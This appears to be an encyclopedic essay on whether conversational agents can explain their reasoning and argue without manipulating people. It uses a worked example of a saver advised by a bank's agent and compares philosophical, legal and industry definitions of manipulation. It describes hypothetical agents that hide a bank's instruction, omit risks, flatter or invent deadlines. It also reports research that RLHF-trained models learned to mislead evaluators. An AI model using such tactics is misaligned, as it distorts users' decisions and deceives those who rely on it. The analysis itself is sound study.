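# Whether conversational agents can explain their reasoning and argue persuasively without manipulating people

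## Explaining, arguing and persuading: the basic notions

A conversational agent is a program that talks with a person in ordinary language. Histories of the field usually begin with ELIZA, a 1966 program that picked keywords out of a user's sentence and replied by fixed rules. Most agents today are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. People ask these agents about money, illness, law and politics. The agents answer with reasons and defend their answers against objections, and people sometimes change their minds.

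According to one common reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), Plato objected to the Sophists, the professional teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, because they aimed at persuasion and cared nothing for truth. Philosophers now draw a similar contrast between rational persuasion, which offers relevant reasons that the listener can examine and reject, and manipulation, which roughly speaking bypasses or corrupts the listener's reasoning. A conversational agent adds a further difficulty, because it is often unclear what produced the reasons it gives.

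### The saver and the two funds

Suppose a saver has £20,000 and wants to put it towards a flat in three years. Her bank offers two funds. The stable fund holds short-term government bonds and has returned about 3% a year. The risky fund holds shares in small companies and has averaged 9% a year, but it lost 35% in its worst year. At the average rates, she would have about £21,900 from the stable fund or £25,900 from the risky one after three years. If the risky fund repeated its worst year right after she invested, she would have £13,000 left. She asks the bank's conversational agent which fund to choose. It recommends the stable one, and she asks why.

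She may want to know how the recommendation came about. The agent explains this by identifying what produced the recommendation, whether that was something in her question, in the bank's instructions to the agent, or in the workings of the program. Suppose the bank is short of investors in the stable fund and has instructed the agent to recommend it to every customer this month. Because that instruction produced the recommendation, a reply that leaves it out doesn't explain the recommendation.

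Or she may want to know whether the recommendation is good, which calls for a justification. A decent one is that she needs the money in three years, and a bad year in the risky fund would leave her little time to recover. The bank's motives do not weaken this reason. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction, in which a justification gives reasons to think a decision is good but need not describe the process that led to it.

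In people too, the reason that supports an act can differ from the reason they did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a reason in favour of the tax, but the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Philosophers call a consideration that favours an act a normative reason, and the consideration someone acted on a motivating reason. Whether a program can have motives is a hard question, but it can stay open here because, for an agent, "the reason that produced the answer" need only mean whatever caused it.

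Decades ago, software designers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. Many of these systems "explained" a result by putting the relevant rules into words, but this proved inadequate. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that developers then began to supply justifications, which researchers argued led to better adoption. The review warns that relying too much on justification can shift the aim from explaining towards persuading. It also holds that no text is an explanation in itself, because it has to be useful to a particular person with particular knowledge and purposes. A printout of every number inside a language model would be complete, but it wouldn't help a typical user understand the model's answer. An explanation can therefore fail because it misdescribes the process or because it doesn't improve the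 listener's understanding.

The saver then objects that three per cent barely keeps up with prices. The agent replies that inflation may well cancel her gain, but that a repeat of the risky fund's worst year would take £7,000 of her deposit. The agent is now arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. Argumentation is the activity of exchanging reasons to support claims or to defend and challenge positions, especially where there is doubt or disagreement. To argue well, the agent has to answer the objection the saver raised, which a good opening justification may not do.

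Arguments and explanations use the same words ("because", "so", "since") and are easy to confuse. According to eCampusOntario's *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, someone who explains why a claim is true presumes that people accept it, while someone who argues for it presumes that somebody doubts it or might. In an example the chapter takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a doctor's prediction that Susan will catch the measles is good evidence that she will, but it doesn't explain why she would. A single passage can both argue and explain, and the logician S. N. Thomas found such passages so common that he dropped the distinction from his textbook.

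The distinction matters in practice, though, for an agent that gives advice. If the agent explains why the stable fund suits the saver best before she has agreed that it does, it presents an open question as settled. The eCampusOntario chapter warns that an audience given an explanation too early may be lured into supposing that the claim is true.

Finally, the agent has persuaded the saver if its words have led her to believe or do what it recommended. Most theorists regard this as the main effect that arguers intend, but eCampusOntario's *The Concept of an Argument* points out that people also reason their way to conclusions alone, and that arguments need not serve to persuade anybody. Persuasion doesn't require arguments either, since advertisements persuade people without offering any. Whether good arguments do persuade is largely an empirical question, and the evidence in the Stanford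 Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mixed. Good arguments often sway people in experiments, but several researchers have found that they have almost no effect on beliefs that people regard as part of who they are.

An agent can succeed at one of the four acts while failing at the other three. A candid agent might tell the saver that the bank instructed it to recommend the stable fund this month. It has fully explained its recommendation, but it has given her no reason to choose the fund and answered no objection, and she will probably take her money elsewhere. Another agent might cite the three years without mentioning the instruction. This justifies the recommendation but misreports its origin. If the agent can only repeat itself when she brings up inflation, and she buys the risky fund out of irritation, it has failed at the other three acts.

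Arguing can occur on its own. Suppose the only change is that the money is for her retirement in thirty years, which she never mentions and the agent never asks about. She objects that the stable fund charges fees, that it might lock her money in, and that the government might default. The agent has a good reply to each objection, and she runs out of objections but is still not persuaded. She is probably right, since someone investing for thirty years can wait out bad years. Throughout, the agent keeps the bank's instruction hidden. Now suppose that, instead of replying to her objections, the agent writes that savers like her are all moving their money today and that people who hesitate end up with nothing. If she then signs, the agent has persuaded her without explaining, justifying or answering anything.

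### Two kinds of agent

How closely an agent's stated reasons can match its real ones depends a good deal on how the agent works. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) surveys agents that make explicit use of arguments. Many of these agents reason over a stored set of arguments, which researchers write by hand, collect from volunteers, or extract from documents with software. The store also records which arguments attack which others. When a user types something, the program matches it to the store, works out which arguments survive the attacks on them, and replies with one of the survivors.

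For the saver, the store might hold the recommendation ("you need the money in three years, so choose the stable fund"), an objection ("inflation will eat the return") and a reply ("a fall of 35% would cost you far more"). The objection attacks the recommendation and the reply defeats the objection, so the recommendation stands. Such a program can answer "why?" by showing the path it followed. One system in the survey answers questions about COVID-19 vaccines and, when asked, gives the facts that support its reply and its reasons for discarding opposing arguments.

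Castagna and colleagues compare nineteen of these systems. Eight are meant to persuade, on subjects such as eating meat, university fees and cycling in the city, and five are meant to explain. Building a store of arguments takes a lot of work, and the finished agent can usually discuss only one narrow topic. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that agents such as ChatGPT outperform these systems.

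A large language model has no such store. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with only this training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

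Part of that further training uses human ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the standard starting point. A team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors compared answers that models had written to about 33,000 prompts and marked which they preferred. The team used these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.

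The reward model gives each answer a single number, $r$. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores them without new human judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

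Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt (21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3). But the score estimates what a rater would like, and the last step doesn't check whether an answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

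RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert places it between the imitation of sample answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. He says human ratings largely shape style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want, so they have to keep the model from optimizing it too far. No program can check, on the day the saver asks, whether she should buy the stable fund, so training for advice like this presumably still depends heavily on judgements of what sounds good.

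### The sceptical argument

Put the gap between explaining and justifying together with these facts about training, and a sceptic can argue as follows.

1. The reasons that an agent states may not be those that produced its answer.
2. Developers select agents for their effect on people, and good reasons are not the only thing that moves people.
3. A listener cannot check the reasons at the pace of the conversation.

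Therefore nobody can tell such an agent's persuasion from manipulation.

The sceptic supports premise 1 by pointing to how a language model answers "why?". The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the recommendation, token by token, after training that favoured replies people rate highly. A rater will probably like a clear and sensible account of the three-year horizon, whether or not the horizon affected the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer, and this account can be plausible without being faithful. By using the word "may" in the premise, the sceptic allows that stated reasons are often the real ones, but denies that the saver is in a position to assume so.

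Premise 2 has some experimental support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after RLHF on question answering and programming. Human approval rose, but correctness did not necessarily rise too, and evaluators accepted wrong answers as right substantially more often after RLHF. In the question-answering task, evaluators were completely confident in more of these mistakes. A model optimised for a different reward misled people far less often when it was wrong, and the paper attributes the problem to imperfections in the training reward. The sceptic does not have to suppose that any developer wanted this, because raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward both.

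The third premise is about the saver's ability to check what the agent tells her. She came to the agent because she knows little about funds, and she reads its reply in half a minute. To check it, she would have to look up the risky fund's record, judge whether its worst year could come again, and think of what the agent left out. By then the agent would have given her more to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people detect faulty reasoning fairly well under typical experimental conditions. In real life, most people are not very good at spotting fallacies, particularly when an argument supports what they already believe or concerns a subject they know little about.

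The sceptic holds that three safeguards are missing, and assumes that there are no others. The first is a reliable match between the agent's stated reasons and its real ones, which would let an observer see what the agent had relied on. The second is training that rewards only good reasons, which would reduce the need to look. The third is the saver's ability to check each claim as it arrives, which would make the source of the claims much less important.

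The argument applies most directly to language models. A system with stored arguments can show the path it followed, so premise 1 has less support there, although the system's designers may still have picked the arguments for their effect. In either case, the conclusion is about what people can know and does not imply that any agent has manipulated anyone. The saver may have received good advice for good reasons, but according to the sceptic, neither she nor the bank nor anyone reading the conversation afterwards could establish this.

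## What separates manipulation from rational persuasion

The sceptic concludes that nobody can tell an agent's persuasion from manipulation. Assessing this claim requires knowing what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle surveys their proposals in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). In his running example, Irving wants Tonya to choose X over Y and has failed to convince her with reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about Y, nag her, or sulk until she gives in. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find one definition that covers both exaggeration, which tricks Tonya, and nagging, which only wears her down.

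### Coercion, deception and nudging

Some related kinds of influence are easier to define. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) describes coercion as influence through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. If the bank threatened to seize the saver's £20,000 unless she bought the risky fund, it would be coercing her. She would understand what was happening and reason soundly, but she would have no acceptable alternative.

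The boundary with manipulation is blurry because pressure comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation because the patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most writers who take this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

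El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as the special case of manipulation that gives the listener false beliefs. An agent that falsely tells the saver the risky fund has never lost money deceives her. If it instead manipulates her by playing on her guilt about letting her savings sit idle, it may not give her any false beliefs.

A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influence that is supposed to help people choose better, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthy food at eye level. Philosophers have not agreed on which nudges are manipulative. Patients, for example, are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into one another, but it doesn't follow that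 one of them may deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door. A conversational agent is in the surgeon's position whenever it gives advice, since it has to mention something first and leave something out. Having to make these choices doesn't in itself make the advice manipulative, but it doesn't excuse every choice of order and emphasis either.

### Five conversations with the saver

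The saver still needs her £20,000 for a flat in three years. Suppose she leans towards the stable fund and would still choose it with all the relevant information and plenty of time to think. The agent might try any of the following.

1. One-sided facts. The agent says, truthfully, that at average rates she would have had £25,900 from the risky fund and only £21,900 from the stable one. It leaves out the 35% that the risky fund lost in its worst year, and she buys that fund.
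2. An accurate appeal to fear. The agent asks her to imagine finding £13,000 in her account in the month she wanted to buy the flat. This frightens her into choosing the stable fund, and the danger is about as bad as it feels.
3. A flood of true claims. The agent supports the stable fund with sixty accurate and representative statements about bond yields, credit ratings and fees. She stops reading after ten, decides that anything with so much evidence behind it must be right, and signs.
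4. Announced flattery. The agent says that it is about to flatter her because flattered customers buy more. It then tells her that she has the instincts of a professional, and that professionals choose the risky fund. She laughs, enjoys it, and buys the risky fund.
5. No intentions. An automatic process has tried thousands of messages and kept whichever brought the most money into the risky fund. The winner warns her that she has nine minutes left to invest, although nothing happens when the nine minutes run out. Nobody at the bank wrote this or wanted it, and the program (let us assume) has no intentions. She hurries and buys.

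None of the philosophers below discusses this saver, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions to her.

### Bypassing reason

Intuitively, rational persuasion engages a person's reasoning and manipulation bypasses it, but it is unclear how literally to take "bypasses." Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would literally bypass reasoning by making someone buy a drink without deliberating. Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that none of Irving's tactics works like that, because Tonya thinks about what he says and then decides. The saver also deliberates in all five conversations, so on the literal reading the agent never manipulates her.

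A looser reading counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. That is too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new, and it would be odd to call dressing up for a job interview manipulation. On this reading, the accurate appeal to fear is manipulative and the one-sided facts are not, since the saver reasons well from the facts she has. That seems backwards. One could count fitting emotions as part of reason, but would then have to say which emotions fit, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

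Several philosophers therefore keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but drop the claim that it bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons in order to make her respond to them badly. Irving, for example, needs Tonya to reason, but to reason badly. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Such accounts still have to specify which reasons they mean. For example, a saver's financial interests, her moral reasons and the reasons she would give herself can support choosing different funds.

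### Faulty mental states

In his early account, from 1996, Noggle starts from the observation that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of such standards.

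This account handles appeals to fear well. The agent may describe the £13,000 in frightening terms if the fear matches the risk, but it would be manipulating the saver if it terrified her over a trivial fee. The account also explains why it is wrong to present one-sided facts. The saver's new beliefs may all be true, but she attends only to the average return, when the worst year matters more to someone who needs the money soon.

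Noggle's followers and critics disagree over whose standards determine whether someone has been manipulated. Suppose a salesman sincerely believes that everyone should panic about missing out on stock market gains, and he makes a saver panic. He hasn't manipulated her if manipulation means inducing mental states that the influencer himself considers faulty, but he may well have if the states must actually be faulty.

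Pressure is harder to explain, because a teenager who nags for a phone need not give his parents any false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 revision called the Mistake Account, Noggle proposes that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. On this view, parents who give in to pressure make a different kind of mistake: they choose akratically, meaning against their better judgement. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is an open question, because parents who buy the phone to get a quiet evening may have judged that the quiet is worth the money.

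### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. On their view, an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition suits digital technology because a user rarely knows what a platform has recorded about her or why it shows her one message and not another.

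Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that being hidden is neither sufficient nor necessary for influence to be manipulative. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't notice the nurse assisting at the operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim is fully aware of it. Some philosophers have replied that the manipulator's intention stays hidden, but the intention is also plain when a teenager manipulates someone by nagging.

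Klenk admits that no longer requiring manipulation to be hidden creates a problem, which he calls the demarcation dilemma. If the saver can see how the agent is influencing her and goes along willingly, it is unclear what is wrong. If she doesn't go along willingly, the influence starts to look like coercion. Requiring hiddenness avoids the dilemma by separating manipulation from both open persuasion and open threats, but it fails in the case of the announced flattery. The agent has told the saver exactly what it is doing, so by the standard of Susser and colleagues it doesn't manipulate her. Yet flattery can work on people who recognize it, and announcing it doesn't make it a reason to buy shares.

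### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's paraphrase, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons for her to do so. An adviser who frightened the saver with the £13,000 because frightened customers sign quickly would therefore be manipulating her, while an honest adviser who used the same words to make vivid a risk she has underrated would not.

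So the transcript alone doesn't show whether the agent manipulated someone, and an observer has to ask how the agent, or whoever built it, came to choose those words. This bears on the sceptic's second premise, that developers select agents for their effect on people. If the training rewarded whatever raters approved of, without distinguishing good reasons from effective ones, the result would be a very clear case of careless influence.

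The objection is that this proves too much, since a model with such training would manipulate even when it gave excellent advice, because the advice wasn't selected for its quality. The best reply is probably that carelessness comes in degrees. Raters sometimes reward good reasons, and training on problems whose answers a program can check rewards correct answers directly. But this reply requires a threshold for how much care is enough, and Klenk's definition alone doesn't set one.

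### What the listener would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation and deception by their effect on the listener, regardless of the speaker's mental state or method. The standard is what the listener would endorse in what he calls semi-ideal conditions, where she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to a choice and has had enough time to think, given its difficulty. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour away from what she would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it tends to do the same to her beliefs.

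The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney doesn't assume that the listener draws the right conclusions from the information, deliberates well, or has unlimited time. He wants conditions that experimenters could roughly reproduce with real people, so that nobody has to settle in advance what it is rational to believe or good to want. He also asks what the informed listener would endorse for her actual self, which can differ from what she would do once informed. For example, an informed saver has nothing left to read, but she might endorse waiting and reading more for her actual self, who has read nothing.

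For beliefs, Tarsney gives a simple measure. Let $p$ be the probability that the saver now gives to a claim, $q$ the probability that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and $p'$ the probability that she gives it after hearing the agent. The agent's statement is deceptive if it tends to increase the distance:

$$|p' - q| > |p - q|$$

Suppose an investor puts the chance of a heavy loss in a risky fund at 10%, but would put it at 30% if she had full information. Reassurance that lowers her estimate to 5% is deceptive. A warning that raises it to 25% isn't, but one that raises it to 60% is, because her estimate is then off by 30 points instead of 20. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney compares the option she would have chosen if the agent had said nothing with the one she chooses after hearing it. The agent manipulates her if it tends to lead her to an option that she would consider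 worse if she had full information.

True statements can still be manipulative. Tarsney mentions a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes when he knows that everyone will, and a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. The saver who hears only about average returns is misled in the same way as the channel's viewers, by a selection of true facts.

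This account gives surprising results in both directions. The flood of sixty claims is not manipulative, because it leaves the saver with the fund she would endorse, even though she couldn't have checked the claims. An honest mistake that leads someone to a worse fund may be manipulative. Tarsney is openly willing to count AI behaviour as deceptive or manipulative even when nobody would call it that in a human. He thinks AI systems should meet a stricter standard, partly because people have learned to discount the exaggerations of lawyers and advertisers, and partly because humans are roughly equally persuasive and so can take only limited advantage of one another.

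### Doing without a definition

All of these proposals have counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of conditions fits every case of manipulation. For Cohen, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency, or treating the person as a mechanism to operate.

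The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a more practical view in a 2025 book. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. This works for legislators, who can ban false deadlines without deciding what they have in common with sulking. It helps less with new tactics, which an agent that generates its own messages is likely to produce. Under Sunstein's approach, the false nine-minute deadline is an obvious candidate for a rule and the accurate appeal to fear is not. The other three conversations would depend on where the legislator drew the line, so the table below omits his approach.

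| Account | One-sided facts | Accurate fear | Flood of true claims | Announced flattery | No intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, literally | No | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Yes, if the agent means to skew her attention | No | Only if it means to inflate her confidence | Yes, if it means to inflate her view of herself | No |
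| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if she couldn't easily discover the omission | No | Yes, if she doesn't notice that the quantity sways her | No | No, unless the bank's use of the program counts |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Only if chosen without regard to her reasons | Yes, if chosen for its bulk | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-ideal endorsement (Tarsney) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

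*"Yes" means that the agent manipulates the saver.*

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the one-sided facts, which count as manipulation, or nearly do, under all but the two versions of bypassing reason. They disagree more about the flood. In a table note on a related case, El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguing with someone in technical terms she can't understand is not rational persuasion, and drifts towards manipulation in disguise. The saver, by contrast, could have understood any one of the sixty claims, but she can't examine them all. If rational persuasion means offering reasons that the listener can examine and reject, the flood doesn't qualify either. It may be neither rational persuasion nor manipulation. This matters for agents in particular, because supplying large numbers of facts is one of the main ways they persuade people in experiments.

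### Whether manipulation requires intent

The nine-minute deadline raises the separate issue of intention. Almost anyone would call the deadline manipulative if a salesman had made it up. Most of the definitions above mention intention, and Renzo and Gorin refer to what the manipulator does intentionally or deliberately. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of those that define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, and reads it as also requiring an intentional influence on someone's attitudes.

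One reason to require intent is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. A stranger who mentions on the bus that shares are rising might lead the saver to choose the risky fund, but he hasn't manipulated her. Calling something manipulative also implies blame, and it seems odd to blame something that wasn't trying to do anything. The complaint that a manipulator treats people as levers to pull also makes sense only if someone is pulling them.

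Critics reply that human manipulators often lack the intention in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it, even if they aren't aware of that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Those who think manipulation requires intent can deny that Joan is manipulative. It is harder to deny that small children are, since they seem able to manipulate their parents long before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

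These examples weaken the requirement but don't remove it, because Joan and the child still want something. A language model may not want anything, and Thormann (2026) summarises the dispute over whether it does. Bender and colleagues argue that language models only predict the next word, with no intention to communicate, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model only plays roles. Goldstein and Lederman disagree, as do Cappelen and Dever. They argue that models could have beliefs and intentions, because attributing such states is the best way to interpret their behaviour. Others argue for the same conclusion based on how models represent information internally.

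If the definition of manipulation requires an intention, nobody can say whether an agent manipulates people until the dispute over whether models have mental states is settled. Tarsney regards that as a reason to drop the requirement. Even if everyone agreed that models had mental states, it would be difficult to work out which ones a given system had. People understand each other's motives through introspection and long experience, neither of which helps much with a language model. Tarsney adds that the danger to the listener is the same whatever happens inside the system.

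One option is to look for the intention to manipulate in the people behind the agent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that an account of manipulation based on trickery works when criminals use a model to mass-produce fraudulent messages.

The paper objects that this doesn't help when the manipulation emerges from the system itself, which may be an even greater threat than deliberate misuse. Tarsney gives the example of a political campaign whose model writes an individual text message for every voter. Some of the messages may mislead voters even though nobody on the staff has read them or meant them to mislead. The nine-minute deadline is a similar case, because the bank had the ordinary goal of getting more deposits.

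Another suggestion is that a system manipulates if it behaves *as if* it were intentionally trying to change someone covertly. Tarsney thinks this brings back most of the old difficulty, because a system might consistently push its users in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of aims. The Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes a weaker requirement, that the influence not be accidental. This excludes the stranger on the bus but not the deadline, which was kept through thousands of trials because it influenced people. However, not all non-accidental influence is manipulation, since good teaching isn't accidental either.

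Defenders of an intent requirement still have a strong objection to judging manipulation by effects alone. Suppose an agent gives the saver last year's interest rate because the bank's website is out of date, and she picks the worse account. Under Tarsney's definition, such errors are manipulative if they tend to mislead customers. But that label blurs the difference between making a mistake and manipulating someone. The two problems also need different remedies. The bank can quickly correct its website, but if it removes one false deadline, a process that selects messages for their persuasive effect will produce another.

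Klenk's account keeps that difference without requiring an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how it would apply to technology. A system would manipulate to the extent that it operates with no concern for whether its influence reveals reasons. Alternatively, the carelessness could be the designers', because they failed to make sure that the system would avoid manipulative methods. Under either version, the deadline is manipulation and the outdated interest rate is usually a mistake. Other philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is manipulation-like, but this seems to be largely a disagreement about words once everyone accepts that the saver needs protection from it.

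Intent probably does matter for deciding whom to blame and how severely. It may also help with prediction, and Tarsney concedes in a note that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. But if manipulation required intent, the nine-minute deadline wouldn't count as manipulation, because nobody meant it to manipulate. The lack of intent is a poor reason to tell the saver that nothing went wrong.

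### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from the result of the persuasion, while process harm is damage that the method of persuasion does to the person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and may also involve outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, an agent might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder.

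The saver could suffer either harm without the other. If the agent gives her a fair account of both funds and she chooses the stable one, inflation may still erode her gain. If instead it hurries her into the stable fund with a false deadline, she ends up with the fund she would have wanted, but the agent has interfered with how she chose it. On Tarsney's account, this second wrong isn't manipulation, because she would endorse the choice. At most he could call the deadline deceptive, since it changes her beliefs about how long she has. His standard doesn't measure outcome harm either, since it depends on what she would endorse and not on how the investment performs.

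Not everyone accepts that the process is harmful in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, such as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Noggle describes a case in which Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. His manipulation supports a choice she made autonomously, so it is hard to say that he acted wrongly on balance. Still, it would have been better to help her honestly. This suggests that the process matters morally but that other considerations can outweigh it, which is roughly the view that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt.

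There are also practical reasons to judge how an agent influences people rather than the outcomes. Outcomes vary from person to person. An agent that persuades people to count calories helps some of them and endangers anyone who is already underweight. People also disagree more about which outcomes are bad than about whether manipulation is bad. And developers can examine what a model writes before they release it, whereas harm to a particular user may appear years later and have several causes. The drawback is that manipulation and rational persuasion often occur together. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame his client about her body in the same conversation, so a single verdict on the whole conversation may not be very informative.

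### Definitions in law and in industry

European law focuses mainly on the outcome of manipulation. According to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also classify the Act's accompanying voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as focused on outcomes.

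A 2023 draft of the ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, set several conditions that all had to be met. The system had to use techniques that operate beyond a person's consciousness or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. These techniques had to have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person had to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision had to cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

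The draft's reference to consciousness recalls the hidden-influence account and the literal version of bypassing reason, but the draft also requires harm. It supports both positions on whether manipulation requires intent, because it covers distorting effects that nobody aimed at but also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It compares the saver's decision with the one she would otherwise have made, whereas Tarsney's test depends on what she would endorse with full information.

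Under rules like these, the accurate appeal to fear and the flood of true claims are almost certainly lawful, because she still ends up with the fund that suits her in both cases. The announced flattery is probably lawful too, because she knows about it and can still inform herself. It is less clear whether the one-sided facts and the nine-minute deadline are lawful. A regulator would have to decide whether leaving out the 35% loss is a deceptive technique, whether a deadline that no person devised counts as purposeful, and whether the prospect of losing £7,000 is significant harm.

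Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation, or to related concepts, in the documents they publish about their models. Google DeepMind has published the fullest definition among the works discussed here. In the 2024 version by El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked there, a model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to undermine the quality or independence of people's decision-making.

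This definition comes closest to Noggle's faulty mental states combined with the idea of damage to reasoning, and it requires neither concealment nor significant harm. It also leaves out intent, since only the output's likely effect matters. The 2026 version by Akbulut and colleagues is less clear on intent, because it describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Read literally, the added word would exclude the nine-minute deadline, which the 2024 version plainly covers. It is hard to believe that the company wants this result, since both papers concern language models, and whether they can deliberate about anything is disputed.

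Of the five conversations, the 2024 definition clearly permits only the accurate appeal to fear. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering among manipulative strategies, but they also hold that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They say cherry-picking contributes to manipulation, which counts against the one-sided facts. They list flattery as a way of building trust that carries some risk of process harm, and the definition treats it the same whether or not the agent announces it. Whether the flood of sixty claims is manipulative depends on whether it overwhelms the saver's judgement. However, Google DeepMind uses these definitions to evaluate models, and they don't by themselves forbid an agent to say anything.

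## Whether an agent's explanation reports its actual reasoning

On some accounts of manipulation, such as Klenk's, whether an agent manipulated the saver depends on how it chose its words. Asking the agent is the natural way to find out, but this only helps if the reply reports what actually happened inside the program. The sceptic's first premise is that the reply may not do so.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

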